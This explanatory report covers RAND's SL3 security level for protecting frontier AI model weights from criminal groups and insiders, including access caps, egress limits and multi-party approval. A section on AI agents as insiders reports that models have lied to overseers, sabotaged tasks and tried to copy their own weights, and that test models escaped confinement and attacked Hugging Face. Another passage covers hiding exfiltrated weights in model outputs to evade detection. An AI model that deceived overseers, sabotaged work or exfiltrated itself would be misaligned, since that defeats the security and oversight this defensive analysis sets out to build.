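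The 262 controls would average about eight per route if each affected only one route, and the average is higher where controls overlap. Overlap helps because one safeguard may still work when another fails, an approach called defence in depth that RAND took into account when it set the 2024 benchmarks. But a single badly implemented control can also weaken the defences on several routes. For instance, an auditor who finds that a company has given too many people access to the weights has to reconsider its protection against password theft, bribery and dishonest suppliers.

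RAND concluded that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organization from the others. For example, installing every software update on time does not stop an employee from accepting a bribe. But some controls also help against routes other than the ones a company adopts them for. Background checks aimed at dishonest employees also make it somewhat harder for a state to plant a candidate, even though that route scored 1 for the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

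## How do the controls stop an outside criminal group?

To steal the weights, an outside criminal group has to get into the company's systems, spread from the first machine it controls, reach the weights, and move a very large file out. A defender at SL3 puts safeguards at each stage. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 lists specific measures, some with deadlines and quantities, and the NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, has related entries for most of them. The 2026 framework does not necessarily require the numbers in the 2024 benchmark, such as a deadline for software updates.

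The table matches RAND's 2024 measures to entries in the catalogue. The matches are only a guide, since RAND arranged the measures in its own categories.

| Stage | Measures in the 2024 SL3 benchmark | Related entries in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Hardware security keys, fast software updates, supplier checks | IA-2 (authentication), SI-2 (fixing flaws), SR-6 (supplier reviews) |
| Extending access | Checks on every request, dedicated machines, anomaly detection, decoys | AC-4 (information flow), SC-7 (network boundaries), SI-4 (monitoring), SC-26 (decoys) |
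| Reaching the weights | Few central copies, narrow interfaces, encryption, guarded buildings | CM-12 (information location), SC-28 (stored data), SC-12 (encryption keys), PE-3 (physical access) |
| Moving the weights out | Limits on output, monitoring of outgoing traffic | SC-7(10) (preventing exfiltration), SI-4(18) (detecting covert exfiltration) |

A theft from the American retailer Target in late 2013 went through similar stages. The thieves logged in with a refrigeration contractor's credentials, moved to more sensitive parts of the network, installed malware on the cash registers, and sent the details of about 40 million payment cards out of the network. In a 2014 analysis that RAND cites, US Senate committee staff found that Target had missed chances to stop them at several points.

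### Getting in

Deceiving an employee is one of the most likely ways for a criminal group to get in. Typically, the group leads the employee to a copy of the company's login page, then uses whatever the employee types to log in to the real one. A code sent by text message adds little protection, because the employee will type that too.

From SL2 upwards, RAND calls for hardware security keys that follow the FIDO standard. Each key is a small device holding a secret number that never leaves it. When an employee logs in, the website sends a fresh challenge, and the key produces a signature tied to both the challenge and the site's address. A fake page has a different address, so any signature it collects won't work on the real site.

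An intruder who controls an employee's laptop can wait for the employee to log in and then use the open session. To make this harder, RAND wants employees to use the key again for every sensitive action, or at least whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. Criminals also call help desks, pretend to be employees who have lost their keys, and ask for new ones. The procedure for replacing a key therefore has to be about as strict as the login.

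At SL3, software should enforce security rules wherever possible, so that security doesn't depend on people remembering them. For example, the company can disable links in emails from outside and block USB devices that it hasn't approved. To show why this is needed, RAND cites the millions of emails meant for the US military that went to Mali because people typed ".ml" instead of ".mil".

Software updates fix flaws that criminals already know about. NIST's SI-2 requires an organization to install security updates within a period it chooses. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 suggests installing critical updates within two days on staff devices and seven days on production systems, compared with seven and 21 days at SL2. A device that misses the deadline loses access. But the 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and the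 fix had been available for more than two years. A deadline for company devices would have prevented this only if the company had also kept home computers away from its sensitive systems.

No update protects against a zero-day, so the company has to give attackers fewer programs to attack. The "attack surface" is all the places where an attacker can try to get in, and RAND calls reducing it the key theme of SL3. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Removing software that nobody needs also removes its undiscovered flaws. The code that handles the weights should be simple and include as little outside code as possible.

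Criminals can also get in through a supplier, as they did through Target's contractor. Under the 2024 benchmark for SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must match the company's own security, and no outside service may have access to the weights. RAND extends the checks to hardware, including air conditioners. The company also keeps an inventory of all the software on its devices, so that when someone discovers a malicious package, the security team can find the affected machines without searching every one.

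These checks would probably not have caught the corrupted SolarWinds update, which came from the genuine supplier through the usual channel. Installing updates quickly makes this kind of attack worse, because the malicious code arrives sooner. A company can test each update on isolated machines first, but this uses up part of the two or seven days.

### From the first machine towards the weights

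The first machine an intruder controls may be of little use, such as a recruiter's laptop. In older office networks, a computer inside the building could connect to most of the others, so one compromised laptop exposed them too. Under an approach called zero trust, the company's systems check who is making each request, from which device and for what, even if it comes from inside the network. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes four stages towards this: traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. RAND matched them to SL1 through SL4, so a company at SL3 should have reached at least the advanced stage.

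The company also divides its network so that the machines holding weights accept connections from the office only through a few controlled gateways. NIST control enhancement SC-7(5) requires these gateways to block all traffic that the company hasn't specifically allowed. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, machines that store weights or encryption keys can't run less secure applications or be shared with other organizations, though cloud customers often share machines to save money. Dedicated machines keep an intruder from breaking into a weaker program and reaching the weights from there.

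RAND's August 2026 design for highly secure data centres takes separation much further than SL3 does, using links that carry data in only one direction. Those data centres have limited connectivity and fixed software, so a developer whose researchers change their code every day could hardly work that way. SL3 gateways still let data flow in both directions, so the company has to monitor the gateways.

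Each time the intruder tries to cross a gateway or use a new account, the company has a chance to notice. From SL2 upwards, RAND wants every sensitive interaction recorded in a log that accepts new entries but no edits, which makes it harder for intruders to erase their tracks. At SL3, software also looks for anomalies, such as a jump in outgoing data, unusually long connections or model outputs that people can't read. Staff manually review a sample of the traffic. They also compare the software in use with a read-only reference copy, called a gold image, because a difference may mean an intruder has altered a program.

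The SL3 benchmark also includes honeypots, which are decoys with no legitimate use. One might be a storage folder named as if it held a new model. No employee has a reason to open it, so an alarm from it is much more likely to signal a real intrusion than one from a busy research server.

Security alerts help only if someone acts on them. Target's security software had flagged the thieves' malicious programs, but the company didn't respond in time. From SL2, RAND wants a qualified team on call at all hours. At SL3, it wants a larger team with experience of advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time. This may be one of the harder measures for a young company to adopt, because it can't buy that experience as a product.

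### Reaching the weights

Suppose the intruder now controls the account of a researcher who works with the model. On a loosely run research cluster, the intruder could use that account to read and copy the weights file. Under the SL3 benchmark, the researcher's account doesn't have that access, so the intruder can't use it to copy the weights.

Part of the protection comes from having few copies. RAND wants the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, for instance one each for training, research and the public service, and researchers can't make further copies on their own. Data that people copy for convenience often ends up with weaker protection. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data through a link they had published to share training data. RAND's general AI security guide, by Hodgson and colleagues, lists regular backups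 in secure locations among its weight controls. Backups protect against losing the model, but each one is another complete copy that somebody could steal.

The SL3 benchmark also requires authorized users to work through software that makes copying the weights difficult. RAND recommends three designs and lets the security team add others or reject any it considers too weak.

- **Reviewed services.** The public service accepts text and returns text. Researchers who train the model further need two more functions: one that passes data forward through the model and returns the results, and one that passes corrections backward. Neither returns the weights.
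- **Limited output.** Researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but only a small amount of data can come out.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers work freely on machines with no outside connection, and guards keep electronic devices from entering or leaving.

Services need careful review because a function can look harmless and still give the weights away. RAND's example is code that returns a single weight on request, which someone could run repeatedly until they had the whole model. Many existing workflows, including popular programs for debugging models and studying their internal workings, provide full access to the weights and so fit none of the three designs. Replacing them is probably among the more disruptive parts of reaching SL3.

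Encryption protects the weights from thieves who bypass the software, for instance by taking a storage drive. Starting at SL2, RAND calls for stored weights to be encrypted with at least 256-bit strength. No one can try 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so a thief will look for the key instead. The company keeps its keys in a separate management system, and at SL3 on dedicated machines. Encryption adds almost no protection if the key is in a file beside the weights. It also fails if the intruder takes over a program that has permission to decrypt the weights.

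A group that can't get in over the network may try to enter the building. In the SL3 benchmark, every path from a public space to the machines has at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises for intruders frequently, for example every hour, and search for unauthorized devices perhaps once a month. RAND wants the company or a high-end security firm to do this work, not the building's owner. A planted device could operate for weeks between searches, which is another reason to block unapproved USB devices.

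Criminals sometimes combine physical access with hacking. In 2004 a gang got into the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui, installed software that recorded what employees typed, and used the stolen passwords to try to transfer about £229 million. A security supervisor had let them in, so better locks would not have helped. Stopping that kind of attack also requires controls on insiders, such as staff vetting.

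### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on their way between machines. To run the model, though, a server normally has to decrypt the weights into its memory, where an intruder with full control of the operating system can read them. Confidential computing is a hardware protection that keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor is using it. A typical system works in five steps:

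1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts its contents with a key that stays inside the chip.
2. When a program starts in that area, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The company's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
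4. If both are correct, the key server sends the key for the weights to the protected area over an encrypted connection.
5. The program decrypts the weights there and runs the model, while the operating system sees only scrambled data.

A frontier model runs on many AI chips at once, so all of those chips and the connections between them need this protection too.

With such a system, neither an intruder who takes over the operating system nor a dishonest administrator at the cloud provider can read the weights. But the fingerprint confirms only that the approved program is running, so a thief can still obtain the weights if that program has a flaw or returns too much data. The hardware is also vulnerable. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD confidential computing systems using a device that cost less than $1,000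 and was attached to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, so locked doors and device searches remain necessary.

A company could meet RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 without confidential computing, which RAND first asks for at SL4, and then only "when available". The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step, but RAND judged that it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Without it, a criminal group that gains full control of a server running the model can probably read the weights. The company then depends on limiting and detecting what leaves the server.

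Developers are still working on ways to tie weights to particular hardware. One is the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE, described in Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it doesn't yet show that the approach works in a data centre. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests stronger hardware protection where confidential computing is not secure enough, such as in highly sensitive national security work.

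### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no one can have stolen more than that.

For example, a model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), is a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the connection speed. The table also shows the times for two smaller versions.

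| Outgoing limit | 1 terabyte (8 bits per weight) | 500 gigabytes (4 bits per weight) | 100 gigabytes (a tenth of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example limit for a research server with limited output. The other limits are round numbers for comparison.

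Limiting how fast data can leave the network gives the security team time to find the intruder and cut the connection. At 1 megabit a second, about 11 gigabytes leave each day. If the team needs ten days to find the intruder, the thieves will have 108 gigabytes, or 11 percent of the full file. At 100 megabits a second, they would have the whole file on the first day. A company that takes longer to detect and stop a transfer therefore needs a stricter limit.

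Even part of a model may be useful to a thief. RAND thought it unclear whether 1 percent of the weights would be meaningfully useful. It warned that 25 percent might provide dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text.

Compression weakens the limit by making the file smaller. RAND advises companies to assume a thief will take only 4 bits per weight and, as a further margin, to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. At a tenth of the size, the 93 days in the example become nine. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats compression as a reason to take theft more seriously and discusses limits on transfers inside the company's network as an additional defence.

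Thieves can also split the data among several accounts or connections, so that each stays under its own limit. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a cap on the number of accounts, such as 50. A thief using one account would need almost 42 years to take the 4-bit version of the example model, but a thief using all 50 would need only ten months. Together, the 50 accounts could receive 600 gigabytes a year. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. The two suggestions are compatible only for a model of more than 60 terabytes. A criminal group is unlikely to control all 50 accounts, but it might take over the system that sets their allowances. A company with a smaller model therefore needs a limit on total output as well as on each account.

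Legitimate traffic is a bigger problem, especially for the public service. Suppose a service sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day, with about four bytes of text in each, for a total of 400 gigabytes. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would also let thieves take the full terabyte in two and a half days if they could use all of the capacity. They would more likely use a small part of it, which would take longer but look more like normal use.

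A company can tighten the limit on outgoing data by compressing the model's answers before they leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a company could set a lower limit and still deliver the same text. The paper also outlines an arrangement for the most capable models, in which the strong model only answers questions from a weaker one, within a strict limit on bits, and the weaker model writes the full text for the user.

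The company can also check what the answers contain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves the server to an incoming request, so that an intruder can't send data out directly. A thief could still hide data inside answers to real requests, so a separate system can check whether the model would plausibly have produced each answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested such a method on four models and found that it missed some hidden transfers within 250 responses. Those transfers carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 270 trillion tokens to send 1 terabyte, so the method might make it impractical to steal a whole model this way. It would not reliably stop a thief from sending out a small secret, such as a password.

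The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Part of the disagreement may come from differences between systems. A research server that returns a few measurements can work under a tight limit, but a public service that sends text to millions of people needs a much looser one.

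Limiting output is only one of the three designs for working with the weights in RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3, and software can enforce the limit. An intruder who controls that software could raise it. RAND adds hardware-enforced limits at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues include a hardware limit in their SL5 standard as a last barrier in case detection fails.

### Layers that fail separately

RAND's 2024 benchmarks require two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5. The layers' independence matters at least as much as their number.

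Suppose each of two layers stops 90 percent of attempts. If their failures are unrelated, an intruder has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, chance of getting past both. Now suppose a single administrator's account can switch off both layers, and the intruder has a 5 percent chance of taking it over. The chance of getting past both layers rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 percent. Adding a third, equally effective layer under the same account's control lowers it only to about 5.1 percent. The company would gain far more by protecting the account or dividing its powers, for example by requiring a second person to approve its most dangerous actions.

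Companies can easily create such shared weaknesses by accident. RAND recommends single sign-on even at SL1, so that a company has fewer login systems to defend. But if the same login opens the research cluster, the key management system and the alarm console, an intruder who takes over the login system gets into all three. Two firewalls from one manufacturer may also share a zero-day. NIST's SC-29, "Heterogeneity", calls for a variety of technologies in components that the organization chooses, though it is in none of NIST's three baselines. Variety also gives staff more products to learn, configure and update, and each product brings its own flaws.

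The staff who run each layer may not know what it has in common with the others. Companies hire outside penetration testers to attack their systems and look for ways to combine small weaknesses in different places. RAND requires an external review starting at SL2. At SL3 it adds continual testing, attempts to get into the buildings, and an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. Sharing the designs makes the test more realistic because the testers may have only weeks to study a system that a criminal group may have studied for months.

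Penetration tests can reveal weaknesses to fix, but testers may overlook a route, and the next change to the software may open a new one. RAND's 2024 benchmarks don't call for testers to try taking the weights out until SL4, so a company could meet the SL3 benchmark without ever trying to move a large file past its own limits. NIST's SC-7(10) does require exfiltration tests, at intervals that the organization chooses.

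## How do the controls deal with insiders?

An employee with permission to work on a model can steal its weights without breaking in. The employee's hardware key works, the firewall allows the connection, and the software decrypts the weights for an approved program. The logs of a theft can look much like those of normal work. Controls on insiders therefore have to limit what a trusted person can do alone and help others notice when someone misuses their access.

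RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 contains measures of both kinds, though the 2026 framework may use different figures.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider who steals willingly does so for personal reasons, such as money, a grievance, a political belief or a job at a competitor. They may know where the weights are, which alarms exist and which storage folders are decoys.

Criminals can also bribe or threaten an employee who had no plan to steal anything. Even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal who they are or what they want. They can pose as campaigners for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or disguise a bribe as a fee for trying out a new product. Extortion can start with a small favour, such as copying one file, which the recruiter then threatens to report unless the favours continue. An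 honest employee may therefore be helping a criminal group before realizing that anything is wrong.

RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to careless employees. In 2022 Toyota disclosed that a subcontractor had put source code containing an access key on a public website, where it stayed for almost five years. A firewall can't prevent this kind of accident once someone has legitimately taken the code outside the company.

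The Toyota case also shows why contractors need separate attention. They may have the same access as employees, but another company hires them, checks their backgrounds and knows when they leave. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model. The same weakness could also expose a model's weights, although reaching a model is not the same as copying them.

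### Fewer people with access

The simplest safeguard is to give fewer people access. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 sets a different cap for each type of access:

| Type of access to the weights | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code on a server that limits output | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

The caps get stricter as theft gets easier. Permissions also expire unless the company renews them, so people don't keep access from projects they left long ago. RAND's general AI security guide recommends tying access to a person's role, which makes the access easier to withdraw when the person changes jobs.

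The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how few people should have access. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND chose to rely more on software that makes copying difficult. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to maintain that software and the machines it runs on. A small group is also an easier target for anyone trying to recruit an insider, because there are fewer people to investigate, and it leaves the company short of staff when several people are ill or resign.

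The risk from insiders depends heavily on how many people have access. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of turning against the company in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people would do so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The 1 percent figure is invented for illustration.

| People with access | At least one turns within a year | At least two turn within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
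| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of becoming disloyal in a given year, cutting access from 200 people to 20 lowers the chance of having at least one disloyal person from 87 to 18 percent, which is still high for a single year. The chance of having at least two falls much further, to 1.7 percent. That is the remainder after subtracting the chance that nobody turns (0.99²⁰, or 81.8 percent) and the chance that exactly one person does (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5 percent). A company therefore benefits greatly from making theft require two disloyal people instead of one, especially if it has already cut the number with access.

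Real employees don't become disloyal independently of one another. Layoffs or a bitter dispute about the company's direction affect many of them at once, a recruiter may approach several members of a team, and one disloyal employee can persuade a friend. Suppose that in one year out of 20 a crisis raises each employee's chance of being disloyal to 10 percent, and that in other years it is about 0.5 percent, so the average is still 1 percent. With 20 people, the yearly chance of at least one disloyal person falls from 18 to 14 percent, because disloyalty is concentrated in fewer years. But the chance of at least two doubles, from 1.7 to 3.5 percent, and rules that depend on a second person are weakest during a crisis.

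### Requiring a second person

Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action. In a typical system, an engineer requests a change, and the software holds the request until a second person reviews it and approves it with their own login. The software then makes the change and records both names.

RAND's 2024 SL3 benchmark requires approval from more than one person in two main cases. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, such as the code that controls access to the weights. Copying the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, needs approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, and the company records what happens. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization among its protections for model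 weights, but it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats those protections had to stop.

The US National Security Agency adopted a similar rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a large number of classified files in 2013. Administrators are an obvious group to start with because they can often read almost anything and alter the records of what they have read.

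The approval rule works only if nobody can get around it. RAND warns about three ways to do so: a "force submit" button meant for emergencies, direct access to the files the approval system is supposed to protect, and flaws in the approval software. A thief might also take over a colleague's account and use it to approve their own request.

Even without a bypass, the second person may approve a request without examining it carefully. A reviewer who sees 50 harmless changes a day will probably read the next one quickly, particularly if it comes from a respected senior colleague. The chance of a theft could therefore be higher than the 1.7 percent in the example, because a single thief may need only an inattentive reviewer. It could also be lower, because two disloyal people would still have to find each other and agree to cooperate. In its entry on dual authorization, AC-3(2), NIST suggests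 rotating the people who approve requests, which makes it harder for a thief to rely on a particular accomplice.

Separation of duties divides a process between people in advance, instead of adding a second person to one action. One employee might manage the storage for the encrypted weights while another manages the encryption keys, so that neither can read the weights alone. NIST's AC-5 requires organizations to separate duties, and its discussion gives the example of not letting the people who administer access also manage the audit records. Otherwise an administrator could grant themselves access and then delete the record of it.

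Small companies may not have enough specialists to divide the work. Larger companies tend to lose the separation gradually, as people change teams but keep old permissions, or as managers grant broad access during an emergency and forget to withdraw it.

At SL3, RAND calls for a security review before any sensitive action, and acknowledges that this may cause a significant delay. The delay gives the security team time to spot a theft, but it also gives managers a reason to ask for exceptions. RAND also calls for an external team to test what an insider could do. For example, a tester could start with an ordinary researcher's account and try to get approval for a change that weakens the protection of the weights.

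### Screening, monitoring and reporting

Under the 2024 SL3 benchmark, a company checks the background of every employee and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Repeated screening matters because a person can run into debt, develop a grievance or meet a recruiter long after being hired.

Screening is poor at finding people who hide their motives well. RAND gives the example of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. She was recruited for her political views, which a check of criminal records or bank accounts would not reveal, and she passed a lie detector test while spying. AI companies also have fewer screening tools than an intelligence agency, because US law has barred most private employers from using lie detector tests since 1988. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier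 AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) identifies wider access to government vetting programs as one way the government could help AI developers.

Behaviour monitoring looks for signs of theft, such as employees downloading far more than usual or opening files unrelated to their work. NIST includes its control for detecting unusual account use, AC-2(12), only in the high baseline. RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, because knowing this may deter some of them. But a careful thief who knows about the monitoring can copy slowly and stay within normal patterns.

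Because thieves are rare, most alerts will concern honest people. If a company has 1,000 employees, one of them a thief, and its software wrongly flags 1 percent of honest staff each month, the security team would have to investigate about ten innocent people a month and might still miss the thief. The people doing the monitoring may also be disloyal. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's own case files to see whether anyone suspected him.

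Colleagues can notice things that software can't, such as unexplained wealth or a sudden interest in another team's work. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of exfiltrating data. In almost 40 percent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. This suggests that a good reporting system could catch some thefts earlier, but in most cases nobody seems to have noticed anything. The figure also excludes thieves who were never caught.

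The 2024 SL3 benchmark calls for training employees in what to report, preferably with the security team staging approaches to see whether employees report them. It also calls for an easy way to bring any security risk to the leadership, and a promise that someone will investigate. People may still hesitate to report a friend, and an angry colleague may make a false accusation. A channel that leads only to management is of little use when management is ignoring the risk. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protections in their model of government-enforced security standards, which would give employees another way to report.

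### When someone leaves

Departing employees are a particular risk because they may want to impress a new employer and have little to lose. NIST's PS-4 requires an organization to disable a departing employee's access by a deadline it sets, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview and recover its equipment. NIST advises organizations to consider disabling an employee's account before telling them they have lost their job. PS-7 requires contracting companies to report when any of their staff who hold the organization's credentials leave or change roles.

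The payment company Block disclosed in 2022 that a former employee had downloaded reports about Cash App customers after leaving the company. The employee had needed the reports for work, and apparently nobody had removed the access in time. About 8.2 million current and former customers were potentially affected. PS-4 addresses this failure if the company knows about every account the person used. A shared password or an automated program that runs under the employee's name is easy to overlook.

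Removing an employee's access on their last day does nothing about files they have already taken. In December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files from an internal server and moved them to a personal laptop. He resigned the next month and founded a company that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in 2021. An alert for unusually large downloads might have caught him while he still worked at Google, and a ban on moving files to portable storage would have made the transfer harder.

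The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is closer to the theft of AI models. According to the federal indictment, Ding began taking confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres in May 2022. He copied text from the files into a note-taking program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He did this for about a year, during which he became involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. Google discovered these uploads only after learning in December 2023 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as chief executive of the company he founded. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up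 to 10.

Two of the insider safeguards are relevant to Ding's case. Monitoring outgoing traffic could have flagged a year of uploads to a personal account, even though changing the format hid the text's source. Reporting might also have helped. According to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google office so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China. A colleague who understood why that mattered could have refused and told the security team.

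Neither man took model weights, and many of the controls on weights would not have stopped them. A company can put weights behind software that returns only the model's answers, but engineers have to read design documents to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about research methods, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. Still, in both cases an employee of a company with a large security team took valuable files over weeks or months without being stopped.

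### AI agents with inside access

AI companies now also give AI agents access to their systems. These agents use a language model to carry out tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab in which coding agents can reach some internal systems and a model's access can expand over time. The lab's security is meant to withstand unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones.

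In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organizations should treat misaligned AI models as potential insiders. They reason that an AI agent can meet both parts of the usual definition of insider risk: it can have authorized access, and its actions can cause harm, deliberately or by mistake. In experiments, models have lied to their overseers, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights. Yet most existing government rules define an insider as a person, so programs built on them may leave AI agents out.

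The memo is about government agencies and their contractors, but its argument applies at least as well to an AI developer, where an agent may work close to the weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that bad behaviour in an artificial test doesn't mean a model will behave that way in normal use. However, AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal security test escaped their confinement and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

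Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling agents "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders. An agent has no debts or family for a criminal to exploit, and the prospect of prison won't deter it. A company can also test an agent thousands of times before giving it access and record everything it does, which it could not do with an employee.

RAND's 2024 SL3 measures cover agents only in part. Technical limits, such as restricting how much data a server releases, constrain an agent as much as a researcher, and logs record the actions of both. Controls adapted from the NIST catalogue, whose definition of users includes automated processes, can apply to agents if the company gives each agent its own account with narrow permissions. An agent that uses an employee's account gets all of that employee's access, and the logs may not show which of them acted.

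Measures aimed at human insiders, such as background checks, exit interviews and warnings about prison, have no direct equivalent for AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial testing before deployment, continuous monitoring that can block actions, and controls that limit the damage if an agent evades both.

RAND's 2024 benchmark for multi-party authorization requires approval by two people, so an agent's approval would not count. A company that let one agent check another's work instead would gain little protection if both ran on the same model, because a flaw or deceptive prompt that misled the first could easily mislead the second. But keeping the rule may cancel some of the time an agent saves, since an agent can write code much faster than two people can read it.

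### What the safeguards cost employees

Insider controls affect honest employees every day. Screening every six months can involve questions about money, relationships and travel. Monitoring can reveal when people work, whom they write to and what they read. A company can limit the intrusion by monitoring the systems that hold the weights more closely than other systems, and by restricting who may see the results.

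Heavy monitoring may also weaken employees' loyalty. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues, about 200 US workers did a task, and those told they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat. Thiel's team linked this to a weaker sense of personal responsibility, and found that the effect was smaller when employees thought their employer treated them fairly. A short experiment doesn't show how researchers at an AI company would behave over several years, but the result is a reason to explain the rules and apply them to executives too.

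The controls also slow down work. A researcher who wants to examine a model's internals may have to wait for a review, use unfamiliar software or go to an isolated room without a phone. Of the measures RAND considered for SL4 and SL5, the experts disagreed most about those expected to do substantial harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some of these problems begin at SL3, and they mainly affect the researchers whose work the company most wants to speed up. If the approved way of working is too slow, people will look for shortcuts around the controls on the weights, which a thief can also use.

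## How close are AI companies to SL3?

OpenAI and Anthropic are probably close to SL3 but do not fully meet it. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed both companies at SL3 or just below it, and Anthropic's statements about its own defences suggest the same. There is less public evidence on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and most of it is promises by the companies.

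### The reviews reported in December 2026

Two people familiar with the matter, whose names the newspaper withheld, put OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" the third of RAND's five levels, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's story.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". This is slightly harsher than the view of the anonymous sources, who accepted that the companies might have reached that level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, criticized the companies for spending too little on security given the risks they describe, but Faisal reports no rating from her.

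Some later coverage was less careful about the companies' level. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them "below" SL3 in the summary and "at or below" it in the text. The difference matters because a company just below SL3 is formally at SL2, and RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders.

Two of the world's leading AI developers may not yet have reached SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders. This is more surprising than the danger the headlines focused on, which was hackers working for foreign governments. Even a company that fully meets SL3 would almost certainly be vulnerable to those hackers, because SL3 defences aren't designed to stop them.

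Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the method, because an outside reviewer can't see most of the controls. But it doesn't show that the rating was too low, and in Faisal's account Anthropic did not offer a higher one.

Faisal doesn't report which measures the reviewers found missing, or whether they used RAND's 2024 benchmark or the 262 controls of August 2026, so "just below" could describe very different levels of security. For example, a company that met 250 of the 262 controls may be safe from most criminal groups if the other twelve cover minor procedures. But if those twelve include all the limits on who can copy the weights, one bribed engineer could steal them.

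### What Anthropic leaves out of scope

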